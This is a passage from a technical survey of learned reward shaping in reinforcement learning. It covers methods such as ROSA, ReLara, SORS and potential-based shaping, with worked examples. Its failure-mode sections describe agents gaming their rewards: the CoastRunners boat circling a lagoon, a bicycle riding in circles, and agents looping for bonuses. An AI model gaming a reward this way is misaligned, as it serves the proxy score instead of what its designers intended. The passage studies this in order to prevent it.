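Hu and colleagues tested a harmful shaping function on cartpole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The environment reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The shaping function subtracted 0.1 from the reward each time the Controller brought the pole closer to vertical. A Controller that simply added this function to its reward kept dropping the pole early throughout training. In the version with continuous actions, explicit mapping eventually kept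 the pole up for about 130 steps, and both meta-gradient versions came close to 180, roughly what PPO reached without shaping. The weights on the shaping function had started at 1 and turned negative, so the Controller was rewarded for straightening the pole. When Hu and colleagues restarted training with the learned weights, the Controller learned faster and reached better policies than PPO alone.

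This was an easy case in one respect, since f was wrong in the same way everywhere. A single learned weight for the whole task did better and learned faster than any of the three BiPaRS versions. Hu and colleagues therefore made a shaping function that rewarded the Controller for correcting a lean to the right and penalised it for correcting a lean to the left. With this function, BiPaRS outperformed the single weight, which is stronger evidence that BiPaRS can learn state-dependent weights. Cartpole is also easy to explore, because an untrained Controller drops the pole all the time and the environment reward therefore gives the outer learner useful feedback from the first episodes.

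Mguni and colleagues object that BiPaRS needs a useful shaping reward, whereas ROSA builds its own. "Useful" is too strong, because in the cartpole experiments BiPaRS recovered from a harmful shaping function and also did better than the baselines with a random one. But someone still has to supply the shaping function f, and changing its weight has no effect where f is zero.

The outer learner can also optimise something other than the return on the training task. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on one set of environments and chooses the shaping parameters using a separate validation score, to favour rewards that produce policies that generalise.

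### A reward agent that learns by reinforcement

Differentiating through the Controller's update requires access to that update, which ties the learner that sets the rewards to one family of learning algorithms. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReLara (Reinforcement Learning with an Assistant Reward Agent), which, like ROSA, uses two separate reinforcement learners. ReLara has no switch, switching cost, exploration bonus or subtraction of earlier shaping rewards.

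At each step the reward agent observes the current state and the action that the Controller has just chosen. It outputs a number from a fixed range, and the Controller receives

R + β × (the reward agent's number),

where β is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. Ma and colleagues often got the best results with β at 0.2 or 0.3. Smaller values barely changed the original reward, and larger ones could drown it out and make training less stable. Including the action among the reward agent's inputs generally helped or made no difference.

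The reward agent's own reward is the environment reward alone. It learns by an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic, Q, estimates how much environment reward will follow if the reward agent outputs a given number for a given state and action, and the actor learns to output numbers that the critic rates highly. After each step the critic moves towards the target

R + γ · Q(next state and action, next number).

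Ma and colleagues describe the reward agent's problem as *partially observable*. For the reward agent, the Controller is part of the environment, and its parameters are part of the state. These parameters change in response to the suggested rewards, but the reward agent can't observe them and has to infer them from the Controller's actions.

This model includes the Controller's learning, but the training procedure hardly captures it. In the published algorithm, the Controller picks its next action before it makes any update, so the environment reward, next state and next action in a stored step do not depend on the number the reward agent just output. When the Controller later trains on that step, the algorithm replaces the old number with a new one drawn from the latest version of the reward agent. The critic may therefore be evaluating a number that the Controller never learned from.

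The critic could still link the reward agent's outputs to the Controller's policy indirectly, because the reward agent's memory covers a long stretch of training in which both change. But a correlation between them need not mean that the outputs caused the Controller to improve.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, ReLara nonetheless outscored ROSA on all ten tasks. Its suggested rewards also look sensible in MountainCar, where a car has to reach a flag on a hill. They started as uniform noise, and after 100,000 steps they were higher near the flag. Ma and colleagues attribute part of ReLara's success to the noise itself, because random rewards early in training push the Controller's policy in many directions, which improves its chances of a first success. Their ablation fits this account, since removing the reward agent in the first half of training did more harm than removing it in the second.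 Comparing ReLara with a version whose reward agent stayed random throughout would separate the benefit of noise from the benefit of learned rewards.

Ma and colleagues contrast their cooperative design, ReLara, with ROSA, which they call a zero-sum game. ROSA is not zero-sum, because both of its agents receive the environment reward. The two methods are more alike than the contrast suggests. In both, for example, the agent that sets the rewards gets weak feedback on what those rewards teach the other agent. Bahrpeyma notes that ReLara also has no proof that it converges or preserves the original objective.

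### Learning a reward from ranked runs

The reward-giver can be trained by classification instead of reinforcement learning. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called SORS, which stores the Controller's runs and ranks them by the environment reward they earned. In the maze, a run that reaches the goal in 20 moves ranks above one that takes 40, and both rank above a run that never reaches it. SORS then trains a neural network to assign a reward to each step so that, of any two runs, the higher-ranked one gets the higher total. The Controller trains on this learned reward in place of R, SORS adds the new runs to its collection, and the cycle repeats.

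Earlier methods of this kind relied on people to rank the runs, whereas SORS ranks them by environment reward. It also works with any algorithm for the Controller. The rankings show which runs were good, but not which rewards would help the Controller improve fastest.

The learned reward replaces R, so the method works only if it leads to the same behaviour as R would. Memarian and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible runs in the same order and the environment is deterministic. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the order isn't enough, because the agent also has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another.

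Under the theorem's definition, two reward functions give the same order only if they also agree on ties. A maze run that stops one square short of the goal and a run that never leaves the start both earn 0. A reward function that preserves this tie has to give both runs the same total, so it can't reward progress along the corridor. SORS trains the network to match the ranking but doesn't guarantee an exact match, so the learned reward can still vary along the corridor, though the theorem doesn't cover such a reward.

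Ties also leave the classifier with nothing to learn from early in training, because all runs rank equally until one reaches the goal. LIRPG stalls for the same reason.

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla published EXPLORS (Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping) in 2022 to address this weakness. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that methods which learn a reward purely from the agent's own experience may fail when rewards are extremely sparse, because they don't explicitly encourage exploration. EXPLORS adds an exploration bonus to a learned reward, and alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy. In the maze, the bonus could draw the Controller along the corridor until it reached the goal, and the learned reward could then build on those successes. However, the Controller trains on a sum that includes a changing bonus, an arrangement that Cho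 and Tran blame for poor learning in their mazes.

The table compares the seven methods, with n, m and N as defined for BiPaRS.

| Method | Signal that trains the reward-giver | Does it account for the Controller's update? | Computing cost beyond the Controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA | Environment reward, shaping reward and exploration bonus, minus the switching cost | No | PPO updates for two more policies, plus the bonus |
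| LIO | The giver's environment reward after the recipient's update, minus a charge for payments | Yes, for one update | A second episode, and a derivative through each recipient's update |
| LIRPG | True return of the updated policy | Yes, for one update | A derivative through one update, with no second episode |
| BiPaRS | True return of the updated policy | Explicit mapping: only through the policy's extra input. Meta-gradient: one update. Incremental: earlier updates too | A second batch of experience, plus on the order of m, N(n + m) or Nn³ operations |
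| ReLara | Environment reward, through a critic | In its formal model, but hardly in training | A second actor-critic learner with its own memory |
| SORS | Ranking of stored runs by environment reward | No | Training a classifier on pairs of runs |
| EXPLORS | The agent's performance on the task | Through alternation between reward learning and policy updates | Reward learning, plus the bonus |

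## How can an added reward teach the wrong goal?

A shaping reward can fail in three ways, whether a person writes it or a second agent learns it. It can change which policy is best, so that even an agent that learns perfectly fails at the task. It can leave the best policy unchanged but lead the Controller to settle early on a worse one. And if the Shaper's objective contains terms of its own, such as ROSA's exploration bonus, the Shaper can steer the Controller towards those instead of the task.

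### A bonus worth more than the goal

Suppose the goal is five moves from the start and reaching it earns a reward of 1. To get the agent moving, a designer adds a shaping reward of 0.2 for stepping onto a square next to the start, off the route to the goal. The agent can then collect 0.2 on every second move by stepping on and off this square.

With γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal is worth

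0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

while stepping back and forth forever is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 2.05.

The looping agent earns more than twice as much on R + F, although its true return is 0. It wouldn't do better by looping for a while and then leaving, because it faces the same choice each time it gets back to the start. The two policies are equally good when the bonus is 0.81 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.08, and any larger bonus makes looping the best policy. Such a small bonus can outweigh a goal worth 1 because the agent can reach the goal only once but can collect the bonus without limit.

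A higher discount factor makes the problem worse because later bonuses lose less of their value. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 is enough to cause it. A time limit helps only partly. If the run ends after 50 moves and the agent can observe how many remain, its best policy is to loop for 44 moves and then walk to the goal, arriving on move 49. It completes the task, but with a true return of about 0.09 instead of 0.81.

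Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example without discounting. An agent moves along a row of four states towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any other move gives −1. The designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than the 100 at the goal. With γ = 0.95, the same loop would be worth only about 11, and the agent would do far better to go to the goal. Whether a bonus is dangerous therefore depends on the discount factor and the size of the goal reward, as well as on the bonus itself. In both examples, the agent gains nothing from the loop if leaving a state takes away the bonus it earned by getting there.

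### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that the agent at first earned reward whenever it rode towards the goal and received no penalty for riding in another direction. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

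A similar case is a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to keep touching it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that lack a particular mathematical form. In both cases, the designers rewarded something that usually goes with success but that the agent could repeat without succeeding. A language model that writes reward code can make the same mistake.

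OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

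DeepMind (2020) presents the same race as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. By OpenAI's account, however, nobody had added a reward. The points were the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The environment reward itself was therefore a poor statement of the intended objective. A proof that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged would not have helped, because the optimal policy for the original reward was already to circle in the lagoon. The remedies OpenAI suggests, such as human demonstrations and feedback, give the agent more information about what people want.

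The shaping cases all arise because F is added to R. A tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim compares adding reward terms to a logical OR, since an agent can collect one and ignore the other. In its example, a robot should drive in a commanded direction, but if its reward is forward speed plus a term for facing the right way, it can earn reward by driving fast in the wrong direction. The tutorial multiplies the two terms instead, but then the robot can earn reward by facing away from the commanded direction and driving in reverse, because both terms are negative and their product is positive. Multiplication would also be useless in a sparse-reward task, because R is 0 on almost every move, which makes R × F 0 too.

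### How much an agent can lose

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) measured the harm from training on a shaped reward in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which players harvest resources, build units and fight. In the hardest of their three tasks, the environment reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward was 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit built, and 1 for each worker built, resource harvested or valid attack, so building one combat unit earned more than winning. In one recorded game, an agent trained on this reward had built up its forces but still hadn't won at time step 6,000.

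An alternative called action guidance trains the main agent on the environment reward alone. A second agent, trained on the shaped reward, only supplies actions for the main agent to try, mostly early in training. In the recorded example, an agent trained this way was about to win at step 440.

The table gives the average environment reward per episode over ten training runs. The last column shows the best of six versions of action guidance for each task.

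| Task | Trained on environment reward | Trained on shaped reward | Action guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the map and attack | 3.30 | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| Build combat units | 0.00 | 9.57 | 9.67 |
| Defeat a random opponent | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Shaping beat the sparse reward in every task, but the agents still scored lower than they could have. The size of that shortfall is uncertain in the hardest task, where scores under action guidance varied widely between runs and two of the six versions of action guidance did no better than the sparse reward.

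Agents trained on the shaped reward scored almost the same for building combat units as agents with action guidance, but they harvested all the resources before they began to build. In recorded examples, an agent trained on the shaped reward had three combat units at step 1,410, while an agent with action guidance had three at step 890. The scores are averages of undiscounted rewards, so they don't reflect this delay, which could lose a game against an opponent who attacked early.

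### When the best policy is unchanged but the agent never learns it

In the attacking task, the shaping reward was the reduction in distance between the enemy base and the agent's nearest unit, so a step back subtracted as much reward as a step forward had added. Looping therefore gained the agent almost nothing, but agents trained on the shaped reward averaged one attack fewer per game than those with action guidance. Huang and Ontañón don't explain this difference. The agents may have settled on a slightly slower approach and stopped trying others.

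A policy-gradient agent can get stuck like this because it produces its own training data. As an action becomes less likely, the agent tries it less often and learns less about it. Consider again the corridor with a goal worth 0.5 two squares to the left and a goal worth 1 six squares to the right. An untrained Controller steps left or right with equal probability. If it begins to favour the left, its chance of reaching the far goal first drops very quickly:

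| Probability of stepping right | Runs that reach the far goal first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 540,000 |

A shaping reward that is harmless in theory can still start to teach the wrong goal. Suppose it adds 0.20 for the first step left and, as in ROSA, subtracts an amount one step later that cancels the 0.20 after discounting. The far goal is still the best choice under R + F. But until the value estimate V reflects the later subtraction, the one-step difference is +0.20 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right, so PPO makes the step left more likely.

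Once V includes the later deduction, this push disappears. By then the Controller has reached the near goal many times, and the 0.5 reward there keeps making left more likely. If its probability of stepping right has fallen to 0.2, it will typically go through thousands of runs before it gets any evidence that the far goal is better. ROSA's Shaper relies on the same delay between the added reward and the deduction to push the Controller towards the far goal, so a push in the wrong direction can be just as effective.

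Fading out a harmful bonus may not undo the damage either. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes exploration bonuses with a weight that can shrink during training. Once the weight reaches 0, the best policy is again the one that is best for R. But an agent that has learned to loop near the start now receives 0 on every move. Its value estimates fall to 0 and the gradient vanishes, so nothing it experiences teaches it to leave the loop. It is then worse off than an untrained agent, which moves at random and may reach the goal by chance.

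An agent can also stop exploring even when it receives no shaping reward. In their first experiments, Huang and Ontañón found that the main agent, which never received shaped rewards, sometimes learned nothing useful. They suspected that too many updates on runs with zero reward had made its policy nearly deterministic too soon. This could happen if errors in V push the policy in arbitrary directions before V has settled.

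Huang and Ontañón tested this by skipping every update for which the batch contained no reward. In the task of building combat units, skipping these updates raised the average from 2.95 to 9.48 for a version of action guidance that handed over control quickly. It lowered the average from 8.31 to 6.96 for a version that handed over control slowly, and it didn't help agents trained on the sparse reward alone. They call the results inconclusive.

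Someone who knows a policy that does the task well can find out which failure has occurred by scoring that policy and the learned one on R + F. In the example with the 0.2 bonus, the looping agent earns 2.05 and the direct route earns 0.81, so the reward is wrong, and better learning would only make the agent loop more reliably. In the two-goal corridor, the Controller that goes left earns 0.48 and the route to the far goal earns 0.77, so the reward already favours the right policy and the agent needs to explore more.

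### When the Shaper is rewarded for novelty

Although ROSA keeps its exploration bonus, L, out of the Controller's reward, the Shaper can still gain by sending the Controller to unfamiliar places.

Suppose the Controller has visited every square on a five-move route to the goal 99 times but has never entered a five-square dead-end passage next to it. With the count bonus and γ = 0.95, a run to the goal gives the Shaper 0.81 in environment reward and about 0.05 in bonuses, or 0.86 in total. A run down the passage gives it 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴, or about 4.52, all of it from bonuses. Leaving aside shaping rewards and switching costs, the Shaper earns about five times as much when the Controller enters the dead end as when it reaches the goal.

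In a small maze this incentive soon fades, because each visit lowers the bonus. By the sixth run down the passage, the goal is worth more than another run. But a building with 200 such passages would offer the Shaper 1,000 runs that were each worth more than a run to the goal.

Some bonuses never fade. If the states are images with random static in them, every image is new, so a count of exact images stays at zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that some intrinsic rewards fail to diminish in noisy environments because they treat randomness as something the agent could still learn, and that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. For the Shaper, a bonus that levelled off at 0.05 per step would be worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1 if the Controller stayed among the noisy states forever, which is again more than 0.86. Mguni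 and colleagues tested ROSA in a maze built to contain a distraction.

It is less clear that ROSA's Shaper could learn to exploit this. PPO gives it no direct credit for where the Controller goes in later rollouts, and this weak feedback makes it hard for the Shaper to learn either to teach the Controller or to mislead it. With better feedback, the Shaper would follow its objective more closely, so the bonus in that objective would have more influence on what it learns. LIRPG avoids the conflict because its outer learner adjusts the shaping reward only to raise the true return.

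A novelty bonus is harmless if the agent can collect more of it only by doing more of the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a simplified dictation task, in which the agent must reproduce a sequence of tokens. The longer the agent continues without a mistake, the more environment reward it earns, and its total bonus never decreases. Adding the bonus at any weight therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal. In the sparse version of the task, this holds if the discount factor γ exceeds (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of tokens to get right, so a sequence of 20 tokens needs a γ above 0.95. The proof doesn't quite cover NovelD, one of the bonuses tested, but the measured effects were at most 0.08 in either direction.

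The failure of PPO with DRND on Cho and Tran's reaching task is less reassuring, but Cho and Tran attribute it to the changing sum of rewards, so it doesn't show that the agent had come to prefer novelty. Neither result shows that a learned or intrinsic reward lowered the true return below what the agent would have earned without it. In μRTS, a hand-written reward caused the shortfall, and the shaped agents still did better than the unshaped ones.

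### Values left over from an old reward

A learned reward can mislead the Controller even if each version would be harmless on its own, because the value estimate V reflects rewards from many past runs, including shaping rewards that the Shaper no longer gives.

Suppose the Shaper has been adding reward in a side room, V has learned a value of 0.30 for the room, and the Shaper then stops. The route to the goal has an estimated value of only 0.10 because the Controller has rarely completed it, so the room still looks better at the junction. If each update moves V a tenth of the way towards the room's new value of 0, the estimate takes 11 updates to fall below 0.10. Squares further back can take longer, because one-step updates spread the correction from each square to the next. Meanwhile, PPO may keep making the turn into the room more likely. ROSA updates its Shaper after every rollout, so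 the rewards may change again before V has adjusted.

Algorithms that store old experience may also train on shaping rewards that the Shaper would no longer give. ReLara avoids this by replacing the stored shaping rewards with new ones, but the Controller's critic learned its values from the old rewards, so those values still have to be updated. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so only its value estimates are out of date.

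Slowing the Shaper would give V more time, but the shaping rewards would then lag behind what the Controller needs. Bahrpeyma says that the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

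## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

An agent can profit from a loop if it earns a bonus for entering a square and loses nothing when it leaves. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping reward is safe in every environment if leaving a state costs the agent as much as entering it earned. To build such a reward, a designer assigns a number, Φ(s), to each state. This assignment is the potential function, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

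F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to the environment reward does not change the set of optimal policies, so it meets Mguni and colleagues' condition C.2. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

### Why the potentials cancel

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over a run of T moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

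The potentials in between cancel, as ROSA's numbers do within a stretch of shaping, so only the two ends remain. If the run continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy π therefore has the shaped value

ṽ(π, s) = v(π, s) − Φ(s).

Subtracting the same number from the value of every policy can't change which one is best. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy whose value is 0.01 below the best under R + F is also 0.01 below the best under R.

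For example, suppose square A has potential 0.2, its neighbour B has potential 0, and γ is 0.95. Moving from B to A earns 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Moving back costs 0.2 one step later, so each cycle adds

0.19 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.

An agent that starts on A instead loses 0.2 and then gains 0.19, so it loses about 0.02 over its first cycle after discounting. If it loops forever, its discounted losses add up to 0.2. If it stays on A, it loses 0.01 at every step, which also adds up to 0.2 after discounting. In both cases the total added reward is −Φ(A), as the theorem requires.

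The theorem allows any potential function, but some are more useful than others. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if Φ(s) were the best true return available from s. In the 20-move maze with γ = 0.99, each move toward the goal would then earn a total reward of 0. Ten moves from the goal, bumping into a wall would earn −0.009 and stepping back would earn −0.018, so the agent could pick the right move from the immediate reward alone.

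A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ has to be an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. The agent learned faster with either this potential or half of it than without shaping.

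### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have the potential form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

The argument is short in outline. Suppose two endless routes from the same state earn different totals of F, and the difference is δ. Now choose an environment reward that is worth δ/2 more on the route with the lower total. That route is better on R, but the other one is better on R + F. A shaping reward that is safe in every environment must therefore give the same total to every route from a state. Call this total −Φ(s). It consists of the reward for the first move plus γ times the total from the next state:

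−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives the potential form.

A shaping reward that lacks the potential form can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. In the earlier example, an agent can step on and off a bonus square near the start, and a goal worth 1 is five moves away. With γ = 0.95 and a bonus of 0.05, looping forever is worth about 0.51 and going to the goal is worth 0.81, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. If the goal were 15 moves away, going to it would be worth only 0.49, and looping would be the better policy. The designer therefore has to know roughly where the goal is to know whether the bonus is safe.

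The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any state might lead directly to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves it under the weaker assumption that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to them. This covers a designer who knows that the task is a grid world but doesn't know where the walls are. For that designer too, only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

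A designer who fully knows the task can preserve its optimal policies with more than just potential-based reward changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that do so for a given task.

### What happens when a run ends

In a run that stops after N moves, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. It depends on where the agent ends up, and so on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals that each end the run:

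| Goal | Environment reward | Potential | Reward for entering from a state with potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| g2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should go to g2, but for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), it gets more reward by going to g1. At γ = 0.95, it gets 950 for going to g1 and 109.5 for going to g2. If the run continued after the agent reached g1, the agent would lose the 1,000 as soon as it left, or bit by bit while it stayed. Because the run ends at g1, the agent keeps the reward.

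Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move. This doesn't work, because the agent could collect the same 1,000 on the square before g1 and keep it. Setting the potential to zero at the state where the run ends solves this. Entering g1 then earns 0 and entering g2 earns 100.

A time limit also ends a run, so whatever state the agent occupies at that moment must count as having zero potential. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Suppose the potential in the maze rises to 0.9 on the last square before the goal. The final move then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The subtraction takes back what the agent collected on the way, so it doesn't penalize finishing overall.

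Adding even a constant to every reward can change the best policy. When γ = 0.95, adding 0.1 to every reward has the same effect as giving every state a potential of −2, which doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. But suppose that reaching a goal worth 1 ends the run and nothing corrects for the early ending. If the goal is five moves away, going straight there is worth about 1.27, including the added rewards on the way, while wandering forever is worth 2.

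### Potentials that change during training

A second agent that learns while the Controller learns will keep changing its rewards. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. Let Φₖ be the version of the potential in force at step k. The shaping reward is then

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

with each state's potential taken at the moment when the agent is there. The potential that the agent receives on arrival is then the same number that it gives back on departure, and the sum cancels as before.

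Suppose the potential of square A rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the agent is on its way there. The agent receives 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 on arrival and loses 0.4 when it leaves, and the two cancel after discounting. If the program used the outdated 0.2 for the departure, the agent would keep 0.19 per cycle, so it could again gain reward by looping for as long as the mismatch lasted.

Algorithms that train on stored experience can easily create such a mismatch. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update an old shaping reward. Replacing only the arrival potential with a later version breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both potentials from the current version is valid at that moment, since it is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. But the next recalculation changes the learner's problem, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the learner will learn well from a sequence of changing problems.

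The theorem also guarantees less when the potential depends on the learner itself. If Φ depends only on time, adding a clock to the state is enough to make Φ a function of the state. If Φ depends on the Controller's network weights, the state has to include the weights as well. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process doesn't imply that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original environment.

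The cancellation also matters in games with several learners. Devlin and Kudenko showed that if all agents have the same potential, shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Grześ showed that a nonzero potential at the end of a run can create a new equilibrium.

### Turning any reward into a potential

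Designers often find it easier to say which actions deserve a reward than to put a number on every state. One step in this direction is a potential that depends on the action as well as the state, φ(s, a). Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two forms, which go back to work by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan in 2003:

- Look-ahead advice: F = γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.
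- Look-back advice: F = φ(s, a) − φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action.

Under look-ahead advice, the shaping rewards from a state add up to −φ(s, a). This total depends on the action that the agent is about to choose, so shaping no longer affects every choice equally. The agent has to correct for it. If Q̃(s, a) is the shaped value of an action, the agent should choose the action that maximises

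Q̃(s, a) + φ(s, a).

Adding φ back recovers the original policy. Xiao and colleagues adapt the method to policy gradients and to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried in 2015 to go further and turn any reward into potential-based advice. Let D(s, a) be the reward that the designer would like to add. They looked for a φ whose differences reproduce it:

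γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a) = D(s, a).

Rearranging this gives φ(s, a) = −D(s, a) + γφ(s′, a′), the equation for the value of an action when the reward is −D. The agent can therefore learn φ as it would any value function, alongside its main task. It uses the latest estimate of φ as a changing potential. Once φ has settled, the shaping reward equals D on average.

This result should raise suspicion, because a shaping reward that can come to equal any reward can also come to equal a harmful one. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the agent has to add back the current value of φ at each step to keep the best policy unchanged. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that there was nothing to add back because φ started at zero, but only its first value is zero.

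If D is the earlier bonus of 0.2 for stepping onto the side square, an uncorrected agent loops forever for a return of 2.05 on R + D. For the looping policy, φ is −2.05. Adding φ to that return gives 0, the loop's true return, so the agent prefers the goal again. But the correction also removes D's influence when D is good advice, so the agent loses most of the faster learning that D was meant to provide.

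Behboudian and colleagues ask for a method that accepts any reward as advice, leaves the best policy unchanged and speeds up learning when the advice is good. Their alternative, PIES (Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping), applies the advice to the choice of actions instead of the reward. The agent learns one value function, Q, from the environment reward alone, and separately learns φ as before. It then favours actions with a high value of

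Q(s, a) − ξφ(s, a),

where the weight ξ falls to zero during training. The minus sign is there because φ is the value of −D. Once ξ is zero, the agent acts on Q alone.

Bad advice can still waste time while ξ is large, and someone has to choose how fast ξ falls. But when an ordinary bonus fades out, the agent may have to unlearn inflated values. PIES avoids this because its estimates of the environment return never include the advice. Since PIES never changes the environment reward, it is strictly speaking an alternative to reward shaping.

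### Correcting exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus usually depends on the agent's history, so it isn't a difference of state potentials. In 2024 and 2025, Forbes and colleagues developed three corrections meant to keep the benefits of such bonuses without changing the best policy. Bahrpeyma gives the formulas and their conditions.

PBIM (Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation) is for tasks with runs of N steps. Its potential is the negative of the expected future bonuses, with a special value at the end. The agent then receives its ordinary bonus at every step except the last, when PBIM subtracts the total of all the bonuses. Suppose a run has three steps with bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and γ = 0.95. The discounted total is 0.88. The subtraction happens two steps after the first bonus, so the amount taken from the last bonus is 0.88/0.95², or 0.97. The agent's three rewards are 0.5,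 0.3 and −0.87, which add up to zero after discounting.

The guarantee requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. According to Bahrpeyma, it also requires that the agent's actions not affect the discounted total of the bonuses. This is presumably because PBIM later subtracts an amount based on the average total for the current policy, so an agent that collected more than the average would keep the difference. The second condition is hard to meet, because exploration bonuses are meant to reward some actions more than others. The amount subtracted can also become very large. In a 500-step run with γ = 0.99, it is about 150 times the discounted total of the bonuses.

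GRM (Generalized Reward Matching) lets the designer spread the repayment over the run. If Fᵢ is the bonus at step i, the corrected reward at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) · mₜ,ᵢ · Fᵢ, summing over i ≤ t.

The number mₜ,ᵢ is the fraction of bonus i that is subtracted from the reward at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the run, and a bonus can't be subtracted before the agent receives it. At any moment, the corrected rewards still to come therefore add up to the negative of the bonuses received but not yet subtracted. Later actions can't change this total, so it doesn't affect which action is best. PBIM's formula corresponds to subtracting everything at the last step. If each bonus is subtracted one step after the agent receives it, the corrected reward is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ, which has the same form as ROSA's shaping reward.

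Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in grid worlds with sparse rewards, where uncorrected bonuses led agents to settle on worse policies. Both methods apply only to episodic tasks.

ADOPS (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping) removes that restriction, so the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. It estimates the value of environment rewards and bonuses separately, and adjusts a bonus only when it would reverse the ranking of two actions. If an action has a lower estimated environment value than the current policy, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the sum of its two values is slightly below the same sum for the state. Otherwise, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action's sum is at least equal to the state's.

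For example, suppose a state has an estimated value of 0.5 in environment reward and 0.3 in bonuses, or 0.8 in total. One action leads to only 0.4 in environment reward but earns a bonus of 0.6 now and 0.2 later. Its total is 1.2, so an agent trained on the sum would choose it. With a margin of 0.01, ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 0.6 to 0.19, which lowers the total to 0.79.

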